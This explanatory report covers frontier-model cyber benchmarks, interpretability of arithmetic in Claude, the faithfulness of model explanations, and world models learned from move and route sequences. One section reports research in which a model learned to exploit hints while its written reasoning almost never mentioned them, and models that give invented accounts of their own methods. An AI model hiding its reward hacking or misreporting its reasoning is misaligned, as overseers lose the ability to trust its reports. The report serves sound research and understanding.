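The formula also shows why models with very different abilities can get similar scores on easy tests. Suppose the steepness is 1 and two models have abilities of 4 and 6. They would score 98.2% and 99.8% on a test of difficulty 0, but 27% and 73% on a test of difficulty 5. Similarly, when people first compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both scored near the maximum on many of the available tests, and some comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed a difference between them.

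Epoch AI drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025 and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of it, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. So Mythos Preview was very probably ahead of the trend, but its lead over GPT-5.5 in months is less certain because the intervals overlap. Much of Mythos Preview's high rating comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulations and the smart-contract test, so the index doesn't independently confirm those results.

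In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI calls modestly better than its predecessor. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete a whole attack scenario, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. By then, AISI had also tested the released version of Mythos Preview on a second simulated network, which includes industrial equipment. According to Epoch AI, the model completed that attack in three of ten attempts, after failing in AISI's first evaluation.

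### The dispute over finding flaws

Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. More than 99% of its findings were still unpatched, so the researchers could publish the details of only a few. For some of the others, they published digital fingerprints of their documents so that readers can later confirm Anthropic had the documents at the time. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89% of them. The figure of "thousands" is based on the assumption that the unreviewed reports are about as good.

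The best-known objection came from AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, isolated the code that contained them and tested small, cheap models on it. All eight models detected a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder, but one small model identified its essentials. Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model, and that a company could use cheap models to scan everything.

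Giving a model the right piece of code removes much of the work. A real program may have hundreds of thousands of files, and nobody knows in advance which ones contain flaws. Fort acknowledges that his tests don't show that small models can find and exploit such flaws unaided.

A model could also pass a test of this kind by calling all code unsafe. Two days after the announcement, in response to a reader, Fort gave six models the FreeBSD code before and after its repair, three times each. All six found the flaw every time, but only one consistently recognised that the repaired code was safe. Three reported a flaw in the repaired code on every attempt. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 are flawed. A model that catches all 10 but also flags half of the sound ones would produce about 5,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one. Fort sees the false alarms as a reason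 to build better systems around the models. They also show that recognising a flaw in isolated code is a small part of finding one.

The other main evidence for scepticism comes from curl, a code library for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at discovery. But if few flaws remained in curl, even a much better model would have found little, so the result can't show how the tools would compare on less thoroughly searched software.

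Evidence from other organisations seems to show the opposite. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and organisations that spend far more on searching will find more flaws even with the same tools. Epoch AI concludes that there is a clear jump in exploitation, but that the size of any jump in discovery is uncertain. It suspects that the model is better at discovery mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Being able to write exploits helps with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

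### An expected direction and an unexpected size

Few people following the field would have been surprised that a new model was better at cyberattacks. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that its models' success rate with ten attempts on Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, had doubled in about six months to 76.5%. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes sophisticated cyber skills in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Opus 4.6.

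Mythos Preview improved at exploiting flaws more than expected. Only a month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The improvement was a surprise partly because forecasters lacked suitable tests, and so had little data on exploitation, the skill that would improve most. Cheng and colleagues explain that earlier benchmarks typically required a model to show that a flaw existed, without using it to do harm, and that no public exploitation benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when it came out.

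The skill is "emergent" in the sense of "not targeted by training" if Anthropic's account is right. It only partly fits "not predicted", because the direction of the gain was predicted but its size was not. The third meaning, "sudden with scale", is harder to judge because the tests compare successive products that differ in more than size, so they can't show whether scale caused the jump.

The number of complete attacks can jump without an equally large jump in any single skill. In AISI's simulation, the average number of steps rose from 16 to 22, while the number of complete attacks in ten attempts rose from none to three. This resembles the multi-digit sums, in which small gains on each digit produce a sudden rise in fully correct answers. But an attack combines several skills, and a model that lacks one of them may get little benefit from the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the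 Firefox test after the researchers removed the two most exploitable flaws. From reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic suspects that the model recognised those two as promising but couldn't turn them into exploits, and so neglected others that it could have used. Mythos Preview could both recognise the two flaws and exploit them.

Autonomy can have a large effect too. If a model has a 40% chance of completing each stage of a four-stage attack in one try, it will complete all four less than 3% of the time. If it learns to notice when a stage has failed and can make up to three independent tries at each, its chance per stage rises to 78% and its chance of completing the attack to 38%, although it is no better at any single try. Real tries are seldom independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake. But software often gives clear signs of failure, and AISI found that Mythos Preview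 kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

Human experts also work by trial and error, but few employers would pay an expert to start over on the same program a thousand times. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview do this on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

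## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can answer "36 + 59" with "95" without writing out any steps. Pretraining rewarded it for giving the right number a high probability, but didn't specify a method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation and found that the model's method differs from the one children learn at school. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method.

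### A rough sum and a last digit

The model uses several paths at the same time. One path estimates the sum from the rough size of the two numbers and gets something near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

This works only if the estimate is close. An estimate of 88 would have led to 85, the nearest number ending in 5, so a method like this would probably be wrong by exactly ten when the estimate fails. Another path of medium precision helps narrow the range. The traced steps include nothing that corresponds to carrying a one, which isn't needed because the estimate uses both full numbers and already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

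The last-digit path depends on a memorised table, much like the one-digit sums that people learn by heart. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explain why a network of this kind needs a separate entry for a pair such as 6 and 9. An internal unit becomes active only if the total of its inputs is above a threshold. Suppose that one unit received both digits directly and had to be active whenever they add up to 5. It would have to respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Those two pairs of sums use the same four inputs, so:

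total for (1 + 4) + total for (2 + 3) = total for (1 + 3) + total for (2 + 4)

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one total on the right must be too, so the unit will also respond to a wrong sum. The network therefore first needs units that detect narrower combinations, which a later unit can group by their result.

The unit for 6 and 9 is also active in text without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a list of references, it helped predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the unit for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Dates, tables and measurements give a model many more chances to learn addition than written-out sums, which are rare in ordinary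 text.

### How the tracing works and how often it fails

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes it hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the layers that process each token separately. This network has up to 30 million "features" in place of neurons. Training penalised it for using many features at once, so on average only about 235 are active at each token. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6.

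For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones:

influence of feature A on feature B = activity of A × strength of the connection

They then work back from the answer to the words of the prompt and discard the features with little influence. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the explanation. Wherever the imitation differs from the real model, they add a correction, called an error node, which can affect the answer but is itself unexplained.

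People have to label the features, usually by reading passages in which each one is active. For addition, the researchers could check their labels against all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. They found mistakes, such as a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 that they had thought, from text alone, was for any sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues expect worse confusion in subjects such as refusals, where no one can list every case.

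The tracing describes an imitation of Claude, so the researchers tested its conclusions on Claude itself by reversing the activity of chosen features. Reversing the features for the final 6 in 36 suppressed the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. That looks like the right tens digit followed by the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Reversing the features for rough size disturbed the estimate but not the last-digit path. The experiments are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but the researchers can't yet use them to predict every answer.

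Addition is also a case where the method works well. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Ameisen and colleagues describe several reasons for failure. The method takes as given which tokens the attention heads attend to, so it can't explain why a head attended to a particular token. When a model follows a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier and omits the induction mechanism. On a multiple-choice question, the method didn't show how the model identified the right option. Even the best imitation of a smaller test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

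Anthropic has since released tools for tracing open models. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, people from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the work.

### Partial rules and turning dials

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already described a similar process in individual neurons, based on four open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the neurons apply a partial rule. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in a Llama 3 model becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range slightly more likely. Suppose that a second rule favours results ending in 8 and a third favours results between 140 and 165. Only 158 fits all three, so the three rules together favour it most.

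Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising answers and following a general algorithm. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to do the arithmetic, and the researchers matched 91% of them to a rule. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the answer from the model's internal activity. The probes worked reliably only in the second half of the network, where these neurons are.

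Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a lack of rules. But when the model was wrong, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

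Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. In three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, they found that the internal activity for a number has one part that grows with its size and other parts that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Each repeating part works like a dial:

position of the number a on a dial with period T = (cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

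A dial combined with steady growth makes a helix, like the thread of a screw. To add two numbers, a model can start at the first number's position on each dial and turn it by the second:

| Dial repeats every | Position of 36 | Turn for 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The largest dial would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but its positions are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 4 degrees changes the answer by one. The same error on the dial of ten doesn't change the digit, because the digits are 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the smaller dials for accuracy, just as people calculate with digits instead of reading a slide rule.

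To test whether models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then restored the original number's internal activity. Restoring only the helix had about 86% of the effect of restoring everything. For multiplication by 1.5 it had 66%, so the model probably represents a number with more than the helix. The researchers identified which layers combine the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum, but couldn't isolate the trigonometric step. They accept that turning dials may be one of several methods.

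The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 both applies a partial rule and reads the dial of ten. Ameisen and colleagues regard the accounts as complementary, though they found features in Claude that don't fit on any dial, such as one for results that start with 95. It is still unclear whether one general procedure coordinates the rules. GPT-J got only about 80% of sums below 100 + 100 right, which is poor for an exact algorithm but possible for one that works with noisy dials. All the models in both studies read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

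### A small network that learned a formula

Researchers first found the dial method in a much smaller network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7 because 120 is one full turn plus 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

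It soon got every training example right but did badly on the other pairs, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%, a typical case of grokking. By analysing the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It converts each number into sines and cosines, then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

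cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how fast the dial turns. The main network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then scores every possible answer c, roughly as follows:

score of c = sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five values of k

For the right answer, every cosine equals 1 and the score is 5. One dial alone would separate the answers poorly. With only k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. With all five dials, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 out of 5.

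Few explanations of a neural network are as complete as this formula, which accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced those scores with the formula's values, the loss fell. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, but removing all the others slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the sudden improvement had a gradual cause, as did some of the score jumps in large models. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how much it relied on them, and both measures changed steadily before accuracy on new pairs rose. Training first produced memorised answers, then the general method alongside them. The jump came later, as weight decay, the part of training that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers. But the researchers had to know the formula before they could measure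 progress towards it, so nobody could have used this kind of measure to foresee the jump.

Large models may not learn arithmetic in the same order. Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of a Pythia model saved during training and found that its partial rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. The earliest version they examined could already do arithmetic well, so they could have missed an earlier switch.

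Small networks don't all learn the same method either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for this task. An orderly method can also look disorderly when researchers use the wrong tool. A network's method for multiplying modulo a prime seemed to involve every frequency at once, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed it with a transform suited to multiplication. The network was turning multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Some of what now looks like separate rules in large models might also have a simpler description, though nobody has found one.

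### How people add and how they explain it

With pencil and paper, most people add 36 and 59 in columns and carry the one. In their heads, they often use other methods, such as adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1. They remember that 6 + 9 is 15 without counting, much as Claude uses memorised digit pairs. They can also tell that 815 is wrong without working out the sum, which is similar to Claude's rough estimate.

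The biggest difference is that a person using the column method does one step after another, while Claude, when it answers in one word, runs its paths in parallel. The person can repeat the same few steps for numbers of any length, but Claude must finish within a fixed number of layers. This is closer to how a person adds at a glance than to how they add on paper. A model that writes out its work can also go column by column, so a fair comparison should allow written work for both or for neither.

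Claude explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced this longer conversation and found the same features active. They point out that the model learned to add in a different way from how it learned to explain addition. Training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, while its explanations imitate the ones people wrote about their own methods in the training text. The tracing captures only part of the computation, so it can't completely rule out a carrying step somewhere else. But the steps it found, and the experiments on them, don't match Claude's explanation.

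People misreport their reasons too. *Telling more than we can know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible reason, as an outside observer would. Claude's explanation is similar, since carrying the one is a plausible way to get 95. But a person who adds 60 and then subtracts 1 can usually say so, because they were aware of reaching 96 along the way.

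### Errors that follow from the training

Knowing what a model was trained to do can help predict its mistakes, even without tracing. Biologists reason about animals this way. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that lives on thousands of buried seeds, has a better memory for places than a related jay that depends less on buried seeds. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied the same reasoning to language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. Because pretraining rewards likely text, they predicted that models would do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

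One test used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so a nonsensical message takes no more work than a sensible one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

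A wrong answer can still be a fluent sentence. When GPT-4 was given a message to decode from a cipher with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". It decoded the same sentence perfectly with a shift of 13, which is over a hundred times more common on the internet. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31.

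A word's likelihood in ordinary text can override the cipher. Suppose the model's decoding favours the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as likely to appear there in ordinary text. If the model combines both kinds of evidence, it will favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. This is sensible for prediction, because an odd word in a text is often a misprint. People make similar mistakes when they overlook a typing error, but someone who decodes letter by letter and checks the result can decode nonsense correctly too.

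Training a model to reason reduces these errors, but its accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both figures were far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

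Rare versions of a task caused o1-preview much less trouble. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", the model was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Perfect scores can therefore hide a difficulty that shows up in longer reasoning or on harder examples. These results are from 2024, and reasoning models have improved a great deal since, so the effect may be very different in size in current models.

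### How far to trust a model's explanation

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the result. Reasoning models write their steps before answering and can use them, so the text is more likely to be accurate. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the accuracy of this text by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

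Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six versions of the experiment its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A model may therefore have cheated even if its reasoning shows no sign of it.

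These tests may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, just as Claude can add 36 and 59 without written steps. When a problem is too long to solve in a single pass, the model needs its written steps to reach the answer, so they are more likely to show how it got there. The steps can still leave out why it chose one approach over another.

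A model's explanations of itself might be more trustworthy if it could observe its own internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether Claude models can do this by adding the activity pattern for a concept, such as "bread", while a model was working on something else, and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. To succeed, the model had to report the thought and name the concept. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did this about 20% of the time with the best settings, and it almost never reported a thought when Lindsey had added nothing.

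In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also added the matching concept to the model's earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as its own. So its answer depended partly on a record of its internal state, unlike its account of the sum. But the model had never intended to write the word, and it sometimes invented a reason for writing it.

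## Othello moves, city routes and planetary orbits learned from sequences

Othello-GPT is a small language model that reads and writes only lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data contained no rules or pictures of a board, yet researchers found a record of the current position in its internal activity. They call such a record a world model, an internal representation of whatever produces the text. Later experiments with taxi routes and planetary orbits showed that a network can predict a sequence almost perfectly without having the expected world model.

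### Reading the board from inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The disc on a square can change colour many times in a game, but a list of the moves includes that square only once, when a player puts the disc there.

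In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. They also trained probes, the small classifiers described in the previous section, to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white.

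| Network | Illegal moves among its first choices | Squares the best probe got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

The comparison with the untrained network matters because a flexible probe might compute part of the board position itself from traces of the moves. The same kind of probe did far better on the trained networks, so training must have made the position easier to read.

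Memorizing games can't explain the accuracy either. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another version of the model without any games that opened with one of them, C5. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but only 0.02% of the moves the model ranked first were illegal.

To test whether the network used its record of the board, the researchers altered its internal activity until the probe indicated a different colour for one square, then let the network continue. They compared its most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing moves and illegal ones as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The alteration was just as effective for positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network therefore used the record to choose its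 moves, even on boards that could not have occurred in training.

### "Mine" and "yours"

These probes were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, had misread more than 20% of the squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that those linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories. Training linear probes to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's raised the best accuracy from 75% to 99.6%.

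Suppose one internal number is +1 if a square belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turns +1 means a black disc, but on White's turns it means a white one. A linear probe for black discs gives the number the same weight on every turn, so it can't account for this change. Encoding squares as "mine" and "yours" is convenient for predicting moves because the rule about trapping discs is then the same for both players.

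It also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues could change the owner of a square by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal activity. Errors averaged 0.10 per position with this method, and 0.02 when they used it to remove a disc.

The result holds across several model designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. Accuracy reached 99% in a test that matches a model's representations to the board without labelled examples.

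Krakauer and colleagues list world models among the abilities that other researchers call emergent because training did not target them. Othello-GPT also partly meets their own stricter standard for emergence, because someone who knows which squares are "mine", "yours" and empty can predict the network's legal moves, and how an edit will change them, without looking at the weights.

### One board or many local rules

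Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network doesn't always work out the whole board before the legal moves. Few squares are empty by then, and a growing share of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with only 0.11 errors per position, so the network probably combines several methods.

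"OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, takes this objection further and attributes the network's moves to many local rules, like the partial rules other researchers found in arithmetic. One such rule might make a move to an empty square more likely if the square has an opposing disc next to it and one of the player's own discs behind that. With enough rules for different squares, directions and distances, a network could find nearly all the legal moves.

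A probe can't show whether the network represents the board consistently or uses many local rules, because it may be able to read the whole board from the rules' combined results. The two would differ on unusual positions. A network with a consistent board can apply the same calculation to any position, but a collection of rules will fail where it has gaps.

### Two routes to the same position

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a stricter test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They first showed that a program can nearly always make legal moves without keeping any record of the game. Their example was a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes only legal moves until a column fills up, so if each column holds 1,000 discs, its choices are legal in more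 than 99% of positions.

The stricter test compares what a model accepts after different sequences. Suppose that each column holds only three discs:

| Moves so far | Discs in column 1 | Is column 1 legal next? | Is column 1 legal twice in a row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2, 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | yes | no |

The first two sequences lead to the same position, so the same continuations are legal after both. A model that accepts a continuation after one but not the other is not treating them as the same position. The third sequence leads to a different position, but any column is legal on the next move. The difference appears only two moves ahead, so a test of single moves would not detect it.

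To apply this to a trained network, the researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every step a probability of at least 1%. For each pair of sequences leading to the same position, they generated up to 30 continuations of one sequence and checked whether the network also accepted them after the other. If it rejected any of them, the pair counted as a failure.

### Taxi routes and forced detours

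Vafa and colleagues used the test on models that give directions in Manhattan. They took the starting points and destinations from real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One model trained on the shortest routes and another on random ones.

Both models scored well on ordinary tests. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were possible, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activity more than 90% of the time. For trips not in its training data, the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

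The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. They also applied both tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT, where a detour is an unexpected legal move:

| Training data | Same position treated alike | Valid sequences without detours | Valid sequences with detours at half the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 0% |
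| Random routes | 50% | 99% | 97% |
| Championship Othello | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| Random Othello | 98% | 100% | 99% |

The model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes only 69% of the time when 1% of the steps were detours, and only 8% of the time when 10% were. A driver who knows the streets can usually find a way round a closed road, because they also know how the roads they rarely take connect. The model had learned directions that worked on efficient routes, and a random turn took it off those routes.

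The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's directions, keeping the real intersections and using real streets wherever they could. The map for the model trained on random routes still needed flyovers that don't exist and streets that ran east but were labeled northwest in the model's directions. Occasional mistakes don't explain this, because when the researchers added random mistakes to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

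However, the test of whether a model treats the same position alike is very strict. If a model handles two routes to the same intersection differently at only one turn in 1,000, it will fail about 70% of the time when 30 continuations contain 1,200 turns in total. The model trained on random routes scored 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn, and 50% when they compared complete continuations. It also coped well with detours despite its impossible map. An inconsistent map can therefore be good enough for many purposes, and the detour test better shows whether the inconsistencies matter.

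The Othello results help resolve the dispute about local rules. The same architecture learned a nearly consistent model of the game from random moves but not from championship play. Random games lead to many odd positions, where shortcuts suited to sensible play would produce errors and raise the loss. But the random data sets were also much larger, with 20 million random Othello games compared with 112,000 championship games, and 91 million random routes compared with 2.9 million shortest ones. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

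In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in large language models. They gave eight models puzzles about the seating of three people, and GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. They then gave it pairs of differently worded descriptions that allowed the same seating plans, and asked whether up to five further statements could be true. Its answers matched on every statement in only 21% of cases. If its answers to different statements were independent, this would mean they matched on about 73% of individual statements. These models are now old, but their results show that a model can solve a puzzle without judging every step towards the solution consistently.

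### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Astronomy offers a famous example of prediction without a deeper explanation. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately from the fact that they follow ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other kinds of motion:

force = G × mass of the sun × mass of the planet ÷ distance²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would make the same step. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, described only by positions at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

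The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict forces. They reasoned that a few examples never determine a general rule, so the way a network extends them shows what it tends to assume. A network whose internal model is Newtonian should learn Newton's law easily. But when the researchers gave the fine-tuned model the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

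They also trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and used a search program to find a formula that matched its predictions. In five samples they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was:

force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × first mass))

This formula doesn't include distance. The search program worked properly, since it found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

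Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text must have included Newton's law many times. Each model received the positions from five solar systems and the force at 10 of 450 points in each, but was not told that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor too. The models had to recognise what the numbers were before they could use the law, so the test shows a failure to apply a known law to unlabelled data. Five solar systems are also too few to support a general conclusion.

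"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" offers a possible explanation of the mixed results for Othello. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. The networks need only enough of the board to identify the legal moves, and training doesn't reward them for getting the rest right. Learning to predict moves still helped with other tasks. When trained to tell which colour had more discs, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves got 96% right, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

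*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the design of the orbit experiment made Newton's law unnecessarily hard to learn. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token, so the model didn't receive coordinates as ordinary numbers. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system. Even after training, the tokens reflected the true coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Inaccurate positions make it hard to calculate distances, and therefore the forces that depend on them.

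Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added small random errors to them during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes. They also varied how many earlier positions it could use, then searched for the force and the shape of the ellipse with linear probes:

| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
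| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A short calculation shows why two positions favour Newton:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed. The rest depends on the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a model that has only two positions needs something equivalent to the force. A model that has a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and follow it. The models that fit an ellipse also predicted better, because errors in single positions matter less when there are many.

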